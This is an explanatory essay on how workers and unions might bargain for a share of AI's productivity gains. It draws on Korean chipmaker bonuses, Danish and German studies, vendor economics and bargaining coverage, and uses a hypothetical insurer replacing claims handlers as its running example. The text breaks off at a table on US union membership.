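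In Australia, industry awards, which set minimum conditions, generally require employers to consult staff about major technological change only after making a "definite decision" to introduce it. The insurer would not have to discuss the effects of its claims software until it had chosen to use it. To change this, the forum would have to persuade the government to require earlier consultation, or persuade unions and employers to include it in their own agreements.

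Elsewhere, unions work directly with governments or AI companies. Kochan and colleagues describe a pilot project in Pennsylvania in which the state, as an employer, agreed with the union SEIU to study how public employees could use AI to improve their work. American unions also run joint programmes with vendors such as Microsoft and OpenAI to educate members and suggest better tools. These programmes give workers some contact with the people who design the software, which unions rarely get by bargaining with an employer. But the vendors don't have to accept the suggestions, and the programmes don't cover how to divide the profits.

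### Five types of clause

Sorting these clauses by what workers receive shows that little of the bargaining over AI has been about money. The last column gives estimates of what each type of clause could be worth to the insurer's claims staff, who hope to share a net gain of 15 million euros a year.

| Type of clause | Example | Possible value at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Kaiser informs unions about new AI that monitors performance | Time to prepare, but no money |
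| Surveillance | Agreements limit which data managers may see | More privacy, but no money |
| Job protection | Kaiser's older agreement protects against layoffs | 6 million a year if it keeps 100 unneeded posts |
| Training | Kaiser trains frontline teams to suggest uses for AI | 1.3 million once, at 2,000 euros for each of the 667 remaining handlers |
| Money | Studios pay actors for days on which replicas replace them | 1.5 million a year if staff receive a tenth of the net gain |

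Notice and surveillance clauses can make AI fairer or less stressful to work with, but the company keeps the savings. Dedden says the Italian agreements are about "redistributing the benefits of AI", yet the safeguards she lists are transparency, human oversight and limits on surveillance. Job protection and training give workers part of the gain, though not as pay.

The example in the last row comes closest to a payment clause, but it replaces wages actors would have lost and doesn't give them a share of what the studio saves on sets, crew or shooting time. The writers' rules likewise protect existing rates of pay.

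Unions may also get money from AI without an AI clause. If an insurer's profits rise, its union can demand a larger raise in the next pay round, as the car workers did at General Motors. The contract might not mention AI, so a survey of AI clauses would miss it.

Kaiser already had a way to share savings. A separate joint task force looks for ways to cut costs, and the savings help the company meet targets that trigger bonuses across the workforce. The AI negotiators considered making that task force responsible for AI too, but decided its agenda was too full and AI needed its own forum. Kochan and colleagues were also concerned that treating AI as a way to cut costs might encourage Kaiser to replace workers instead of helping them, though they didn't hear anyone raise this in the talks. AI savings could still help meet the bonus targets, but the AI agreement doesn't promise workers any share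 of those savings.

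## Whether workers can bargain for a share of AI profits

Few agreements give workers a share of what AI saves, but pay could still rise without such an agreement if employers reward staff who get more done. Denmark is a good place to test this. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that Danish workers took up chatbots early, that about 65% of employees belong to a union, and that collective agreements cover 81%.

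An earlier version of that study, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), estimates that 3–7% of the productivity gain from chatbots reached workers' pay. It draws on a late-2024 survey of 25,000 people in 11 occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers. Chatbot users said they saved 2.8% of their working hours on average. For someone who earns 60,000 euros a year, that time is worth about 1,700 euros, and the worker would receive 50 to 120 euros of it.

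The 3–7% figure relies on workers' own estimates of the time they saved and the effect on their pay, and Humlum and Vestergaard advise caution about it. Payroll records are more reliable but less precise. The 2026 version uses them to rule out effects of more than 2% on users' pay, so the records alone are consistent with workers having received up to about 70% of the gain. But 97.7% of users said that chatbots hadn't changed their earnings.

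Comparing users with non-users could also miss what unions achieve. If the teachers' union won a raise because chatbots save time, every teacher would get it, and the comparison would show no effect. That probably didn't happen, since 99.5% of non-users also reported that AI had not changed their earnings.

Danish coverage figures overstate how much unions bargain over pay in these jobs. Collective agreements set no specific wages for almost 60% of the covered workers in the study's occupations, and firms negotiate pay directly with their staff. Yet Humlum and Vestergaard found no clear difference between teachers, whose pay is mostly set centrally, and software developers, who negotiate for themselves. There may have been little money to share yet, because 85% of users spent the time they saved on other tasks.

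Pay may have risen more elsewhere. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) finds that earnings increased in occupations more exposed to language models. Comparing occupations can capture raises that went to both users and non-users of the models, but it can also capture the effects of any other change in those occupations.

### What German tax advisers planned to pay

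Gains that haven't reached pay yet might do so later, so employers' plans also matter. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,736 German tax advisers, whose firms had a median of nine employees. The advisers estimated the share of core tasks that software could already do in each of four tax jobs. Randomly chosen groups then saw a public research institute's estimates, which ranged from 57% for auditors to 100% for tax clerks. Nearly all the advisers had guessed too low.

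Those who saw all four estimates raised their own by 9 to 13 percentage points on average. As a result, they expected higher profits but almost no extra growth in wages:

| Expected growth | Without the information | Effect of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 12.2% | +1.6 points |
| Profit | 10.4% | +2.6 points |
| Wages | 6.3% | +0.3 points |

The gap in euros is smaller than these percentages suggest, because a firm's wage bill is often larger than its profit. If a firm makes a profit of 300,000 euros and pays 450,000 in wages, the owner expects an extra 7,800 euros and the staff get 1,350, or about 15% of the combined gain. But the staff would have to serve more clients to get it, because an official fee schedule fixes many of the prices and a firm earns more from automation mainly by handling more clients per hour.

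These are only expectations, and employers may have to pay more than they planned if clerks leave for better offers. But tax clerks were already scarce, which should have made employers more willing to share. Few firms this small are likely to have a works council, so the experiment mostly shows what employers intend to do when nobody asks them for a share.

### SK hynix's 10%

Workers at the South Korean chipmaker SK hynix have bargained for a share of AI profits. The company makes memory chips for AI data centres, and its profits rose sharply in 2025. In September of that year, it agreed with its unions to put 10% of annual operating profit into bonuses and to remove the bonus cap of ten months' base pay. Employees receive 80% of each bonus in the first year and the rest over the next two.

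Operating profit is what a company has left after its running costs, including wear on its equipment, but before interest and tax. SK hynix made about 47 trillion won in 2025 and had roughly 34,000 employees, so the average bonus comes to:

10% × 47 trillion won / 34,000 = 138 million won

That is about 100,000 dollars each. In practice, people with higher base pay get more.

### The Samsung settlement

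Workers at Samsung Electronics, SK hynix's larger rival, wanted a similar deal. Samsung's main profit bonus couldn't exceed half of an employee's annual salary. According to Lim's *Korea limits scope for strikes over bonuses, AI and factory moves* (2026), demands for a fixed share of profit gained prominence at Samsung late in 2025. On 23 April 2026, about 40,000 union members rallied at the company's Pyeongtaek plant, and the union planned a strike.

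In May, Samsung agreed to pay its chip division a special bonus equal to 10.5% of the division's "business performance", as The Korea Times' *Labor ministry's new guidelines exclude profit-linked bonus demands from mandatory bargaining* (2026) reports. The payment is due in early 2027. Some employees will get more than 400,000 dollars, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. A 10.5% pool can pay that much per person only if the business earns about 3.8 million dollars per employee in a year.

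Samsung's phone, television and appliance staff don't qualify and instead get company shares worth 6 million won (about $4,400), according to 박 (2026), in *'N% 성과급'에 선 그은 정부…노동계·경제계 모두 반발*. The best-paid chip workers will therefore receive around 90 times as much. Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026) reports that about 18,000 people had left the largest union over this gap by early June, and that the union lost its majority.

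### Demands at carmakers, shipyards and software firms

Unions in other industries soon made similar demands, including at companies that earn little from AI. The Straits Times lists several:

| Company | What the union wanted |
|---|---|
| Hyundai Motor | Up to 30% of consolidated profit |
| HD Hyundai Heavy Industries (shipbuilding) | At least 30% of operating profit |
| LG Uplus (telecoms) | At least 30% of operating profit |
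| Kakao (messaging) | Up to 15% of operating profit |
| Hanwha Aerospace, HD Hyundai Electric | No cap on bonuses |

Thousands of Kakao employees went on strike in June, the first strike in the company's history. Hyundai's assembly workers held a three-day partial strike in July. By one estimate, that stoppage could cost Hyundai more than 18.7 billion won an hour, or about a trillion won over 54 hours. Losses of that size give car workers considerable power even without an AI boom in their industry. But in *Profit-linked bonuses at Samsung, SK unlikely to spread across Korean biz*, Nam (2026) expected in August that the chipmakers' bonuses wouldn't become the norm.

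### Fixed monthly pay before the robots arrive

Hyundai's dispute is also about automation. The company plans to use Atlas, a humanoid robot, in its factories. The union wants job guarantees and says no robot may enter a factory without its agreement.

The union and the company have also discussed fixed monthly pay. Suppose an assembly worker earns 4 million won a month for normal hours and another 1.5 million for overtime and night shifts. If robots take over those extra hours, the worker keeps the job but loses 27% of their income. A fixed salary of 5.5 million won would protect that income and give the worker part of the gain from the robots as free time. Some Australian dockworkers similarly want a shorter week without a pay cut.

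This is closer to the insurer's situation than the chip bonuses are, because the money would come from work that machines take over. It also doesn't require calculating how much profit the robots produced. But fixed pay helps only people still on the payroll, and Hyundai could reduce the cost by not replacing workers who retire.

### What Korean unions may strike over

South Korea's revised trade union law, known as the Yellow Envelope Act, took effect in March 2026. It lets unions bargain over more issues and gives subcontracted workers more rights to negotiate with the main contractor. Park (2026) reports in *South Korea rethinks Yellow Envelope Act as labour union demands mount* that critics warned unclear limits could lead to more disputes.

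On 3 September, the Korean labour ministry issued guidelines on which demands are mandatory bargaining subjects. Unions can insist on talks or strike only over these subjects.

| Demand | Can the union insist on it? |
|---|---|
| A bonus set as a share of revenue, operating profit or net profit | No, though the employer may agree to discuss it |
| A bonus set as a share of salary, or as a fixed sum | Yes, if it counts as pay |
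| A say in the decision to introduce AI or robots, or to build a plant | No |
| Terms for transfers or new working patterns that will foreseeably follow | Yes |

Vice Minister Kwon Chang-jun argued that shareholders and creditors also have legal claims, which companies meet from operating profit, so giving a union part of that profit could harm both groups. The ministry added that companies need profits for research and equipment, and that union demands for a share restrict business decisions too much.

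The Federation of Korean Trade Unions called it arbitrary to allow strikes over a bonus based on salary but not over one based on profit. It wants the ministry to withdraw the guidelines, which it says can't limit constitutional rights. Employers think the guidelines still allow too much. According to 박, they want the ministry to exclude staff transfers that result from new plants or AI, because they need to move people quickly.

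The guidelines don't bind the courts, as Lim notes, so a judge could still decide that a profit-based bonus is ordinary pay. Businesses have therefore asked for legislation.

Under the guidelines, Hyundai's union probably can't strike to keep Atlas out of the factories. It can bargain over fixed monthly pay, which is a matter of wages, and over transfers once they become foreseeable. But by then the company may already have ordered the robots, the same timing problem workers face under American and Australian rules.

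### The same money in two forms

The federation has a point about the ministry's distinction. Take a company with 1,000 employees who each earn 60 million won, and an operating profit of 100 billion won. A bonus of 10% of profit gives each person 10 million won, and so does a bonus of a sixth of salary. The union can strike for the second but not for the first, although they cost the same this year. In later years they may not:

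| Operating profit | Bonus of 10% of profit | Bonus of a sixth of salary |
|---|---|---|
| 200 billion won | 20 million each | 10 million each |
| 100 billion won | 10 million each | 10 million each |
| None | Nothing | 10 million each |

In a bad year, the salary-based bonus is worse for shareholders and creditors than a profit share, because the company owes it even when there is no profit. The ministry's concern makes more sense in very good years, when a profit share can pay workers far more than expected.

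A profit share agreed in advance also deters investment less than a demand made once the equipment is running, because of the hold-up problem. The guidelines make profit shares harder to win, so they may encourage unions to ask instead for a large salary-based bonus after each good year, which is harder for investors to predict.

A better objection, from Barclays economist Bumki Son, is that a profit bonus is almost a "free option" for workers. They gain in good years, and Korean law makes it difficult to dismiss them in bad ones. Unions could answer this by accepting lower base pay for a larger profit share, but many workers would find that too risky.

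### Selling AI is different from saving labour

The Korean chip bonuses show that workers can win a large share of profits from AI. But Samsung and SK hynix earned those profits by selling chips to companies that build AI, not by replacing their own staff. The boom made their workers more valuable, and a strike would have stopped production when customers urgently needed chips.

The insurer's claims handlers would be bargaining over far less money than Samsung's chip workers, and while software was reducing the need for their work. If the 667 remaining handlers won 10.5% of the insurer's 15 million euros, the same share as the Samsung workers, each would get about 2,400 euros a year. The 333 who lost their jobs would get nothing unless the agreement included them.

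The Korean case suggests how workers might reach some of the money that leaves the insurer. The AI vendor spends part of its fee on computing, and some of this becomes profit for chipmakers. Unions at those companies can claim a share, but they have no reason to pass it on to claims handlers in another country.

### Who shared in the boom

Bargaining over a company's profit helps that company's workers, and sometimes only those in one division. At Samsung this has split the workforce. One of its three main unions, the National Samsung Electronics Union, recently voted to reject the chip bonus and demand new talks (박, 2026, *삼성전자 전삼노 "성과급 추인 거절"…초기업 "합의 유효"*). More than 96% of voters were in favour, on a turnout of 55%. All the union's delegates from the chip division resigned in protest.

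The union also plans to ask a court to block the payment. Another union has already asked a court to suspend the deal, but the court dismissed the request because the union had left the joint bargaining team before the vote. The largest union insists the agreement is valid and intends to negotiate alone for 2027. Samsung has already opened next year's pay round.

These divisions could make the next deal worse for chip workers too. A company can resist a strike more easily if half its staff think the strikers already earn too much. SK Group chairman Chey Tae-won has signalled that SK hynix may have to change its bonuses if they hurt shareholders, suppliers or the wider industry.

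Subcontracted workers are in a weaker position than Samsung's phone staff because Samsung doesn't employ them. The new law lets them bargain with the main contractor over working conditions that the contractor controls. In July, the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions held a general strike to demand such talks. Under the guidelines, though, subcontracted workers presumably can't strike for a percentage of the contractor's profit either. They would have to ask for higher pay or a fixed bonus, and show that the contractor determines it.

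### Whether a fund could spread the gains

In 2015, SK hynix employees gave up a tenth of that year's raise to improve pay and conditions for subcontracted workers, and the company matched their contribution.

The same method would raise much more money from today's bonuses. If employees gave up a tenth of the 4.7 trillion won pool and the company matched it, the total would be 940 billion won. Split among 20,000 subcontracted workers, that would be 47 million won each, or about 35,000 dollars. The average SK hynix employee's bonus would fall from 138 million won to 124 million. Employees would give up little compared with what subcontracted workers would gain, but the money would still help only people who work for the chip industry.

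A national fund would reach far more people but give each of them far less. If SK hynix's entire pool were divided among South Korea's roughly 22 million employees, each would receive about 210,000 won, or 160 dollars. To help a displaced claims handler much, such a fund would have to either focus on people who lose their jobs or collect from many more companies, as Sweden's short-lived wage-earner funds did.

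Some of the money already reaches the public through taxes. South Korea taxes personal income at this level at about 40% and large companies' profits at about 25%, so the state may initially collect more when Samsung pays a bonus than when it keeps the money. The government could use that revenue for retraining or unemployment benefits without taking more from chip workers.

A larger fund would need their consent or a new law. A union that can win 10% of profit for its own members has little reason to bargain for outsiders, who don't pay dues or vote in its elections. A national confederation has more reason to bargain for them. But in South Korea the company unions negotiated these bonuses, and the confederations couldn't promise an employer that chip workers would accept less.

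## When the gains arise where no worker can bargain

Korean chip workers could claim a share of AI profits because they worked for the companies that earned them. The insurer's claims handlers, by contrast, work for a company that only rents the AI. Part of the 20 million euros the insurer saves each year goes to a foreign vendor before any local negotiation starts, and the rest may also leave the country.

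### What the vendor's fee leaves behind

So far the vendor in this example has charged 5 million euros, a quarter of the saving, but it might charge much less or much more. The table's last column also subtracts the 4 million a year that severance of one year's pay would cost.

| Fee as a share of the saving | Fee, in millions | Left at the insurer, in millions | If the 667 remaining handlers got all of it | Left after severance pay, in millions |
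|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 18 | 27,000 euros each | 14 |
| 25% | 5 | 15 | 22,500 euros each | 11 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 15,000 euros each | 6 |
| 80% | 16 | 4 | 6,000 euros each | 0 |

At a fee of 80%, handlers who won half of the remainder would get 3,000 euros each, and the insurer could truthfully say it had little more to give.

But a local agreement can also push the vendor's fee down. An insurer that owes 4 million a year in severance gains nothing from AI that costs 16 million, so the vendor has to charge less or lose the sale. A vendor that was charging as much as the insurer would pay therefore covers part of the severance through a lower fee. A profit share doesn't push the fee down, because an insurer that gives its staff half of the remaining gain still profits at any fee below 20 million. When the vendor is expensive, a union may do better to ask for a payment for each abolished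 post.

This works only if the insurer knows about the severance before it signs the contract and the vendor negotiates prices with each customer. If the vendor has a single worldwide price list, one insurer's union can't change it, although an industry-wide agreement might.

Competition between vendors will probably affect the fee more than unions do. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company that develops the Claude models, gives an estimate that price cuts reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Chinese open-weight models add to the pressure on prices, and an insurer that runs one on its own computers may pay no developer.

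Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, cautions that open models don't remove the dependence on advanced chips and very large cloud providers. An insurer that has built its procedures around one supplier may also find it costly to leave, which lets the supplier raise its price later. Unions can do little about that, but competition authorities can help, for example by making it easier for customers to switch. But a lower price only moves money from the supplier to the insurer, and the handlers still have to bargain for their share.

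### One job at the vendor

Anthropic's 2026 stock market filing shows how few people a leading AI developer needs. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and more than $6.6 million in revenue per employee over the previous 12 months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). At that ratio, the insurer's fee of 5 million euros corresponds to about one job at the vendor.

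In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 19% of its revenue on personnel and 55% on computing. If the vendor spent its income the same way, about 1 million of the insurer's 5 million would go to the vendor's staff and 2.7 million to computing. Much of the computing money goes to even larger companies. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, puts Anthropic's commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft at $269 billion or more.

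That leaves little profit at the vendor so far. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was about twice its computing costs in the second quarter but only 1.72 times those costs in the third. The company made an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the first nine months of the year. OpenAI's quarterly revenue reached $10 billion, but it has delayed any listing until 2027, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). It therefore has no comparable public filing.

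Anthropic's employees have plenty of bargaining power but little reason to use it for anyone else. Hale (2026) reports in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that each employee costs the company more than $100,000 a month. A claims handler costs less than that in a year. Under Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), employees also get a special class of shares, but those shares carry votes only on certain limited matters.

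As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' returns against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. A laid-off claims handler might be one of them, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty.

### Making the supplier pay

Workers have occasionally made the supplier of a new technology pay for the jobs it replaced. In August 1942, the American Federation of Musicians stopped its members from making records, because recordings were replacing live musicians on the radio and in bars. By November 1944, the major record companies had agreed to pay the union a royalty on each record sold. The union used the money to pay musicians to play free public concerts.

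The musicians succeeded because record companies needed members of the same union to make the next record. AI developers also need people to label text and check models' answers, but those people mostly work for contractors in other countries. In 2023, more than 150 of them met in Nairobi and voted to form a union. Some had prepared data for OpenAI's models for less than $2 an hour. Earlier that year, when one contractor stopped moderating content for Meta, Meta gave the work to another.

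A union of data workers could raise some very low wages, but to help claims handlers in Europe it would have to stop work at many contractors at once and then demand money for workers it does not represent. The claims handlers' own union could act more directly while the vendor still wants their files. It could ask the insurer to let the vendor train on those files only in return for a discount, and to pass the savings on to staff.

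Governments could also set conditions for the vendors they buy from, but European law limits those conditions. When the German city of Dortmund sought a contractor to digitise documents, it required a minimum wage of 8.62 euros an hour, including at subcontractors. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Dortmund couldn't impose this wage on a Polish subcontractor whose employees did all the work in Poland. The ruling is relevant to AI because AI is even easier to supply from abroad than scanned documents.

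Purchasing conditions about information look more promising. Marciniak notes that an employer remains responsible for the AI it uses, even when the vendor's secrecy prevents worker representatives from inspecting it. A government could buy only from vendors that open their documentation to those representatives, and private companies could then ask for the same terms. That would help works councils negotiate over how an employer uses AI, but wouldn't give workers any of the vendor's revenue.

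### Profits that move inside a company group

Suppose the insurer belongs to an international group. A sister company in a low-tax country buys the AI service for 5 million euros and licenses it to the insurer for 17 million. The group still gains 15 million, but the insurer's accounts show a gain of only 3 million. A union entitled to a tenth of the gain receives 300,000 euros instead of 1.5 million.

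Tax authorities require companies in the same group to charge each other what unrelated companies would charge. For specialised software, there may be no similar sale to compare with. The economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that in 2015 multinationals moved 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens.

Unions can protect their members from this by tying their demands to something the group can't move. The insurer can't easily disguise how many posts it has abolished or how many claims each handler settles. Unions can also bargain over the whole group's profit, as Hyundai's union has tried to do. But neither method recovers the tax the country loses. A global minimum tax of 15% recovers some of it, although governments agreed in January 2026 to exempt US-based groups from its main rules.

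Workers can also organise across borders. A corporate group with at least 1,000 employees in the European Economic Area, including at least 150 in each of two countries, must set up a European works council if enough employees ask for one. Only about 1,000 of the roughly 4,000 eligible companies have one. Companies must inform and consult these councils about decisions that affect several countries, which can include new working methods, but the councils can't veto anything.

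Renault did not consult its European works council before announcing in February 1997 that it would close its plant in Vilvoorde, Belgium, which had about 3,100 jobs. French courts ruled that it should have. Renault then held the consultation and closed the plant anyway.

The EU adopted stronger rules in late 2025. Management will have to give a reasoned reply to the council's opinion before deciding, and fines will have to take the company's turnover into account. The European Parliament also wanted courts to be able to suspend decisions when management skipped consultation, but the final text doesn't include this. Governments have two years to write the changes into national law, so the new rules will have little effect before 2028.

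Even then, the rules may not cover the vendor. In September 2025, Anthropic planned to hire just over 100 people in Dublin, London and Zurich, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to triple international headcount, add offices following latest funding round* (2025). Only Dublin is in the European Economic Area. Almost a fifth of the company's 5,300 employees would have to work in the Area before the rules applied.

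Global framework agreements can reach further, because a multinational that signs one promises an international union federation that it will respect certain standards wherever it operates. Teleperformance, a call-centre company whose staff do work that AI could take over, signed one with UNI Global Union in 2022. The agreement protects workers' right to organise but doesn't set their pay.

Such promises are usually hard to enforce. An exception is the accord on factory safety that clothing brands signed after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013. It provided for binding arbitration, and one brand paid $2.3 million in 2018 to settle a case. But the accord covered things like fire exits, which engineers could inspect. To enforce a promise to share AI savings, unions would need access to the group's internal accounts.

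### A rival with fifty employees

The insurer may also lose business to a new company that has used AI from the start. If the new company needs only 50 claims handlers to do the work of 1,000, it pays them 3 million euros a year, while the insurer still pays its 667 remaining handlers 40 million.

An industry-wide agreement doesn't remove this advantage, even if the government extends it to every firm. A 10% raise costs the insurer 4 million and the newcomer 300,000. Severance rules cost the newcomer nothing, because it never employed the people whose work its software does.

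This newcomer is hypothetical, but AI developers are working towards products that would make it possible. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing describes a future in which millions of autonomous AI collaborators work on assignments that last for weeks. Sacra mentions that the consulting firm PwC reportedly used Claude to cut an insurance underwriting process from 10 weeks to 10 days.

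American coal miners had a similar problem with mechanised mines. In 1946, their union won a royalty of 5 cents on each ton of coal for a welfare and retirement fund, and by 1952 the royalty was 40 cents. A mine with a few machine operators paid as much per ton as one with hundreds of men. Insurers could likewise pay 6 euros into a fund for every claim they settle. An insurer that settled 500,000 claims a year would pay 3 million euros, whether it had 1,000 claims handlers or 50.

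The miners' fund ran short of money when demand for coal fell and some mines stayed outside the agreement, and it cut benefits in the early 1960s. Extending an agreement could bring in newcomers that employ people locally, but it would be less useful against a foreign company that sells insurance online and has no local staff. A tax could reach that company, because European countries generally tax insurance premiums where the customer or the insured property is.

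Some people who lose work to AI subscriptions never had an employer. Marciniak cites a study in which freelancers in occupations exposed to text and image generators lost work and earnings after these tools appeared. A good record with past clients didn't protect them. The European Commission has said since 2022 that self-employed people who work alone can in many cases bargain collectively without breaking competition law. That helps them negotiate with clients who still need them, but clients who have replaced them with software have no reason to negotiate.

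### Jobs that never open

If 10% of the insurer's handlers leave each year and it replaces none of them, it sheds 333 posts in just under four years without owing anyone severance.

If the software works fully from the first day, waiting for enough people to leave means paying handlers the insurer doesn't need, which costs about 36 million euros in total. Giving 333 people a year's pay would cost less, at 20 million. The insurer avoids both costs if it introduces the software only as fast as people leave.

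American employers seem to be hiring fewer office workers. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, finds that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005 to 2019 trend would predict, a shortfall of about 4.5%. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the researchers attribute the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

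The size of the shortfall depends heavily on which years set the trend. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* instead projects the 2015 to 2019 trend forward for a somewhat different group of industries and finds about 3 million missing jobs. Those years were unusually steady, whereas the longer period includes the financial crisis.

AI may explain only part of either number. The Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers also point to higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic. Job advertisements give more direct evidence. In industries that use AI widely, the share of entry-level postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed in the wider economy. This fits with AI replacing junior work, but the drop is small.

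Unions can bargain over hiring, though the people who would benefit can't yet join them. Since 2012, agreements in the German metal industry have generally required employers to offer permanent jobs to apprentices who pass their exams, up to the number the company needs. Employers still decide how many apprentices to take on, but unions could also negotiate a minimum intake of trainees or a payment for each post the company leaves empty. However, their current members might prefer a raise, and German plants with a works council hired fewer new people when robots arrived.

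A union cannot bargain for a graduate whose would-be employer never existed. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, wants the government to focus on full employment instead. He proposes using revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. Irwin and Brown also quote his argument that workers with several job offers can demand better pay, so such a policy would both help people find work and strengthen their bargaining position.

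### Strikes when the software keeps working

A strike disrupts the insurer's business but also saves it the strikers' wages, so it hurts the insurer only if:

(1 − a) × D > W

Here *a* is the share of claims that software can handle during the strike, *D* is the weekly cost of a complete stoppage, and *W* is the strikers' weekly pay. Suppose *D* is 3.65 million euros.

| Per week, in millions of euros | Before AI | After AI |
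|---|---|---|
| Handlers on strike | 1,000 | 667 |
| Claims that software can handle | None | 80% |
| Cost of the disruption | 3.65 | 0.73 |
| Wages saved | 1.15 | 0.77 |
| Net cost to the insurer | 2.50 | −0.04 |

Before AI, a four-week strike costs the insurer 10 million, but with AI the insurer makes a little money from it. The 80% may include claims that the software handles badly and the insurer would normally leave to a person, so later complaints could make the strike more expensive than it first looks.

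Strikes have sometimes succeeded despite partial automation. In 1968, about 200,000 American telephone workers stopped work for 18 days, while automatic switching and supervisors kept most calls going. The workers still won a nearly 20% increase in pay and benefits over three years, though inflation soon absorbed most of it. The telephone companies, unlike the insurer, needed the workers to install and repair equipment for a growing number of customers.

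Laws against strikebreaking mostly concern people. Since June 2025, Canada has banned most replacement workers in federally regulated industries, but it isn't clear whether the ban would stop an employer from expanding an AI subscription during a strike. Spain's courts have considered technology more directly. In 2017, the Constitutional Court ruled that the broadcaster Telemadrid hadn't violated the right to strike when it showed a football match during a 2010 general strike, using equipment that it owned but didn't normally use for this. By the same reasoning, an insurer could probably use software it already has to process more claims during a strike.

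A contract could close this gap. Video game performers can already suspend their consent to AI replicas during a strike. An insurer and its union could similarly agree that the software will process no more claims during a strike than it did in the month before. The system's records would show whether the insurer kept to that limit.

Handlers could also ask other workers for support where the law allows sympathy strikes. In October 2023, the Swedish union IF Metall called a strike at Tesla, which employed only about 130 mechanics in the country. Dockworkers refused to unload its cars and postal workers stopped delivering its number plates, yet Tesla still hadn't signed a collective agreement two years later. A foreign AI vendor would be even harder to pressure, because its product doesn't pass through a port or need number plates.

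## Who is still covered, and whether coverage can be rebuilt

IF Metall could call on dockworkers and postal workers in its dispute with Tesla partly because about two-thirds of Swedish employees belong to a union. In most rich countries, that share is much lower. Any plan to share the gains from AI through bargaining therefore depends on how many workers are still covered by a collective agreement, and on whether new laws could extend coverage to the rest.

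### The decline since 1985

Average union density in the OECD fell from 30% in 1985 to 15% in 2024, according to the OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage*. Bargaining coverage fell more slowly, from 47% to 33.6%. Public employees are now about four times as likely to belong to a union as private ones.

The averages hide large differences between countries. The American figures for 2025 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). The other densities below come from JILPT's *Trade union density rates* (2026), a table compiled by a Japanese labour research institute. Coverage for the Netherlands, Germany, Spain and France comes from Eurofound's *Collective bargaining coverage rates in Member States with a national minimum wage* (2026). Danish coverage is Humlum and Vestergaard's figure, and the Austrian and South Korean coverage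 figures are OECD estimates from 2019 and 2018.

| | Density in 2000 | Latest density | Latest coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 72.5% | 60.4% | 81% |
| Austria | 36.1% | 20.2% | 98% |
| Netherlands | 22.3% | 13.8% | 72% |
| Germany | 22.0% | 14.1% | 49% |
| Spain | 14.8% | 12.5% | 92% |
| United States | 13.4% | 10.0% | 11% |
| South Korea | 12.0% | 13.0% | 15% |
| France | 10.8% | 10.1% | 98% |

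France and the United States have almost the same union density, but a French employee is about nine times as likely to be covered by a collective agreement. Countries measure density differently, so small differences in density between them mean little.

### How France covers nearly everyone

Union coverage in the United States stays close to union density, the share of employees who are members, because a union normally needs majority support in a workplace before the employer has to bargain. Suppose an industry has 100 offices of equal size, and one in ten employees at each office belongs to a union. No office has a majority, so coverage could be zero. If the same members all worked in ten offices, the union could win agreements there and coverage would be 10%.

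In France, unions qualify to sign an industry agreement mainly through votes in workplace elections, in which non-members also take part. The labour ministry then usually extends the agreement to every firm in the industry, including those that don't belong to an employers' organisation. Only about one French company in four does belong to one, according to a study cited by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC).

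Austria gets a similar result without relying much on extension. All its companies must belong to an employers' organisation, which signs agreements on their behalf. Slovenia had the same rule until 2005. Eurofound lists Slovenian coverage at 83.1% for 2016 but cites a figure of 66.3% for 2024 from the country's statistical office.

German employers can leave collective bargaining more easily. They can join an employers' association without being bound by its pay agreements, and the government seldom extends agreements to firms that haven't signed them. Coverage in Germany has fallen from roughly 85% in the mid-1980s to 49% now.

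Governments can also withdraw extension. Greece suspended it in 2011 as part of its bailout reforms, and by 2017 collective agreements covered only 13.1% of employees, a smaller share than belonged to a union.

Employers object that extension forces firms to follow terms they never agreed to. Large companies may accept costs that their smaller competitors can't afford. The economist Jeremy Magruder found evidence of this in South Africa, where extended agreements reduced employment in an industry by an estimated 8–13%, mostly at small firms. A large insurer with good AI might agree to generous severance partly because extending those terms would hurt small insurers with worse software.

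One answer is to extend only agreements that already have wide support. The Dutch government generally extends an agreement only if the firms that signed it employ at least 55–60% of the industry's workers. This protects small firms better, but extension then can't help industries where bargaining has already collapsed.

High coverage also doesn't guarantee much bargaining power. The OECD warns that coverage can be high even where unions are weak or agreements expired long ago. In France, the lowest pay rates in many industry agreements have at times been below the legal minimum wage. Such rates have no effect, so they don't give a claims handler any share of the savings from AI.

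### Coverage in the jobs AI can do

In the United States, unions are weakest in many of the industries where AI can do much of the work.

| American industry or group, 2025 | Union members |
|---|---|
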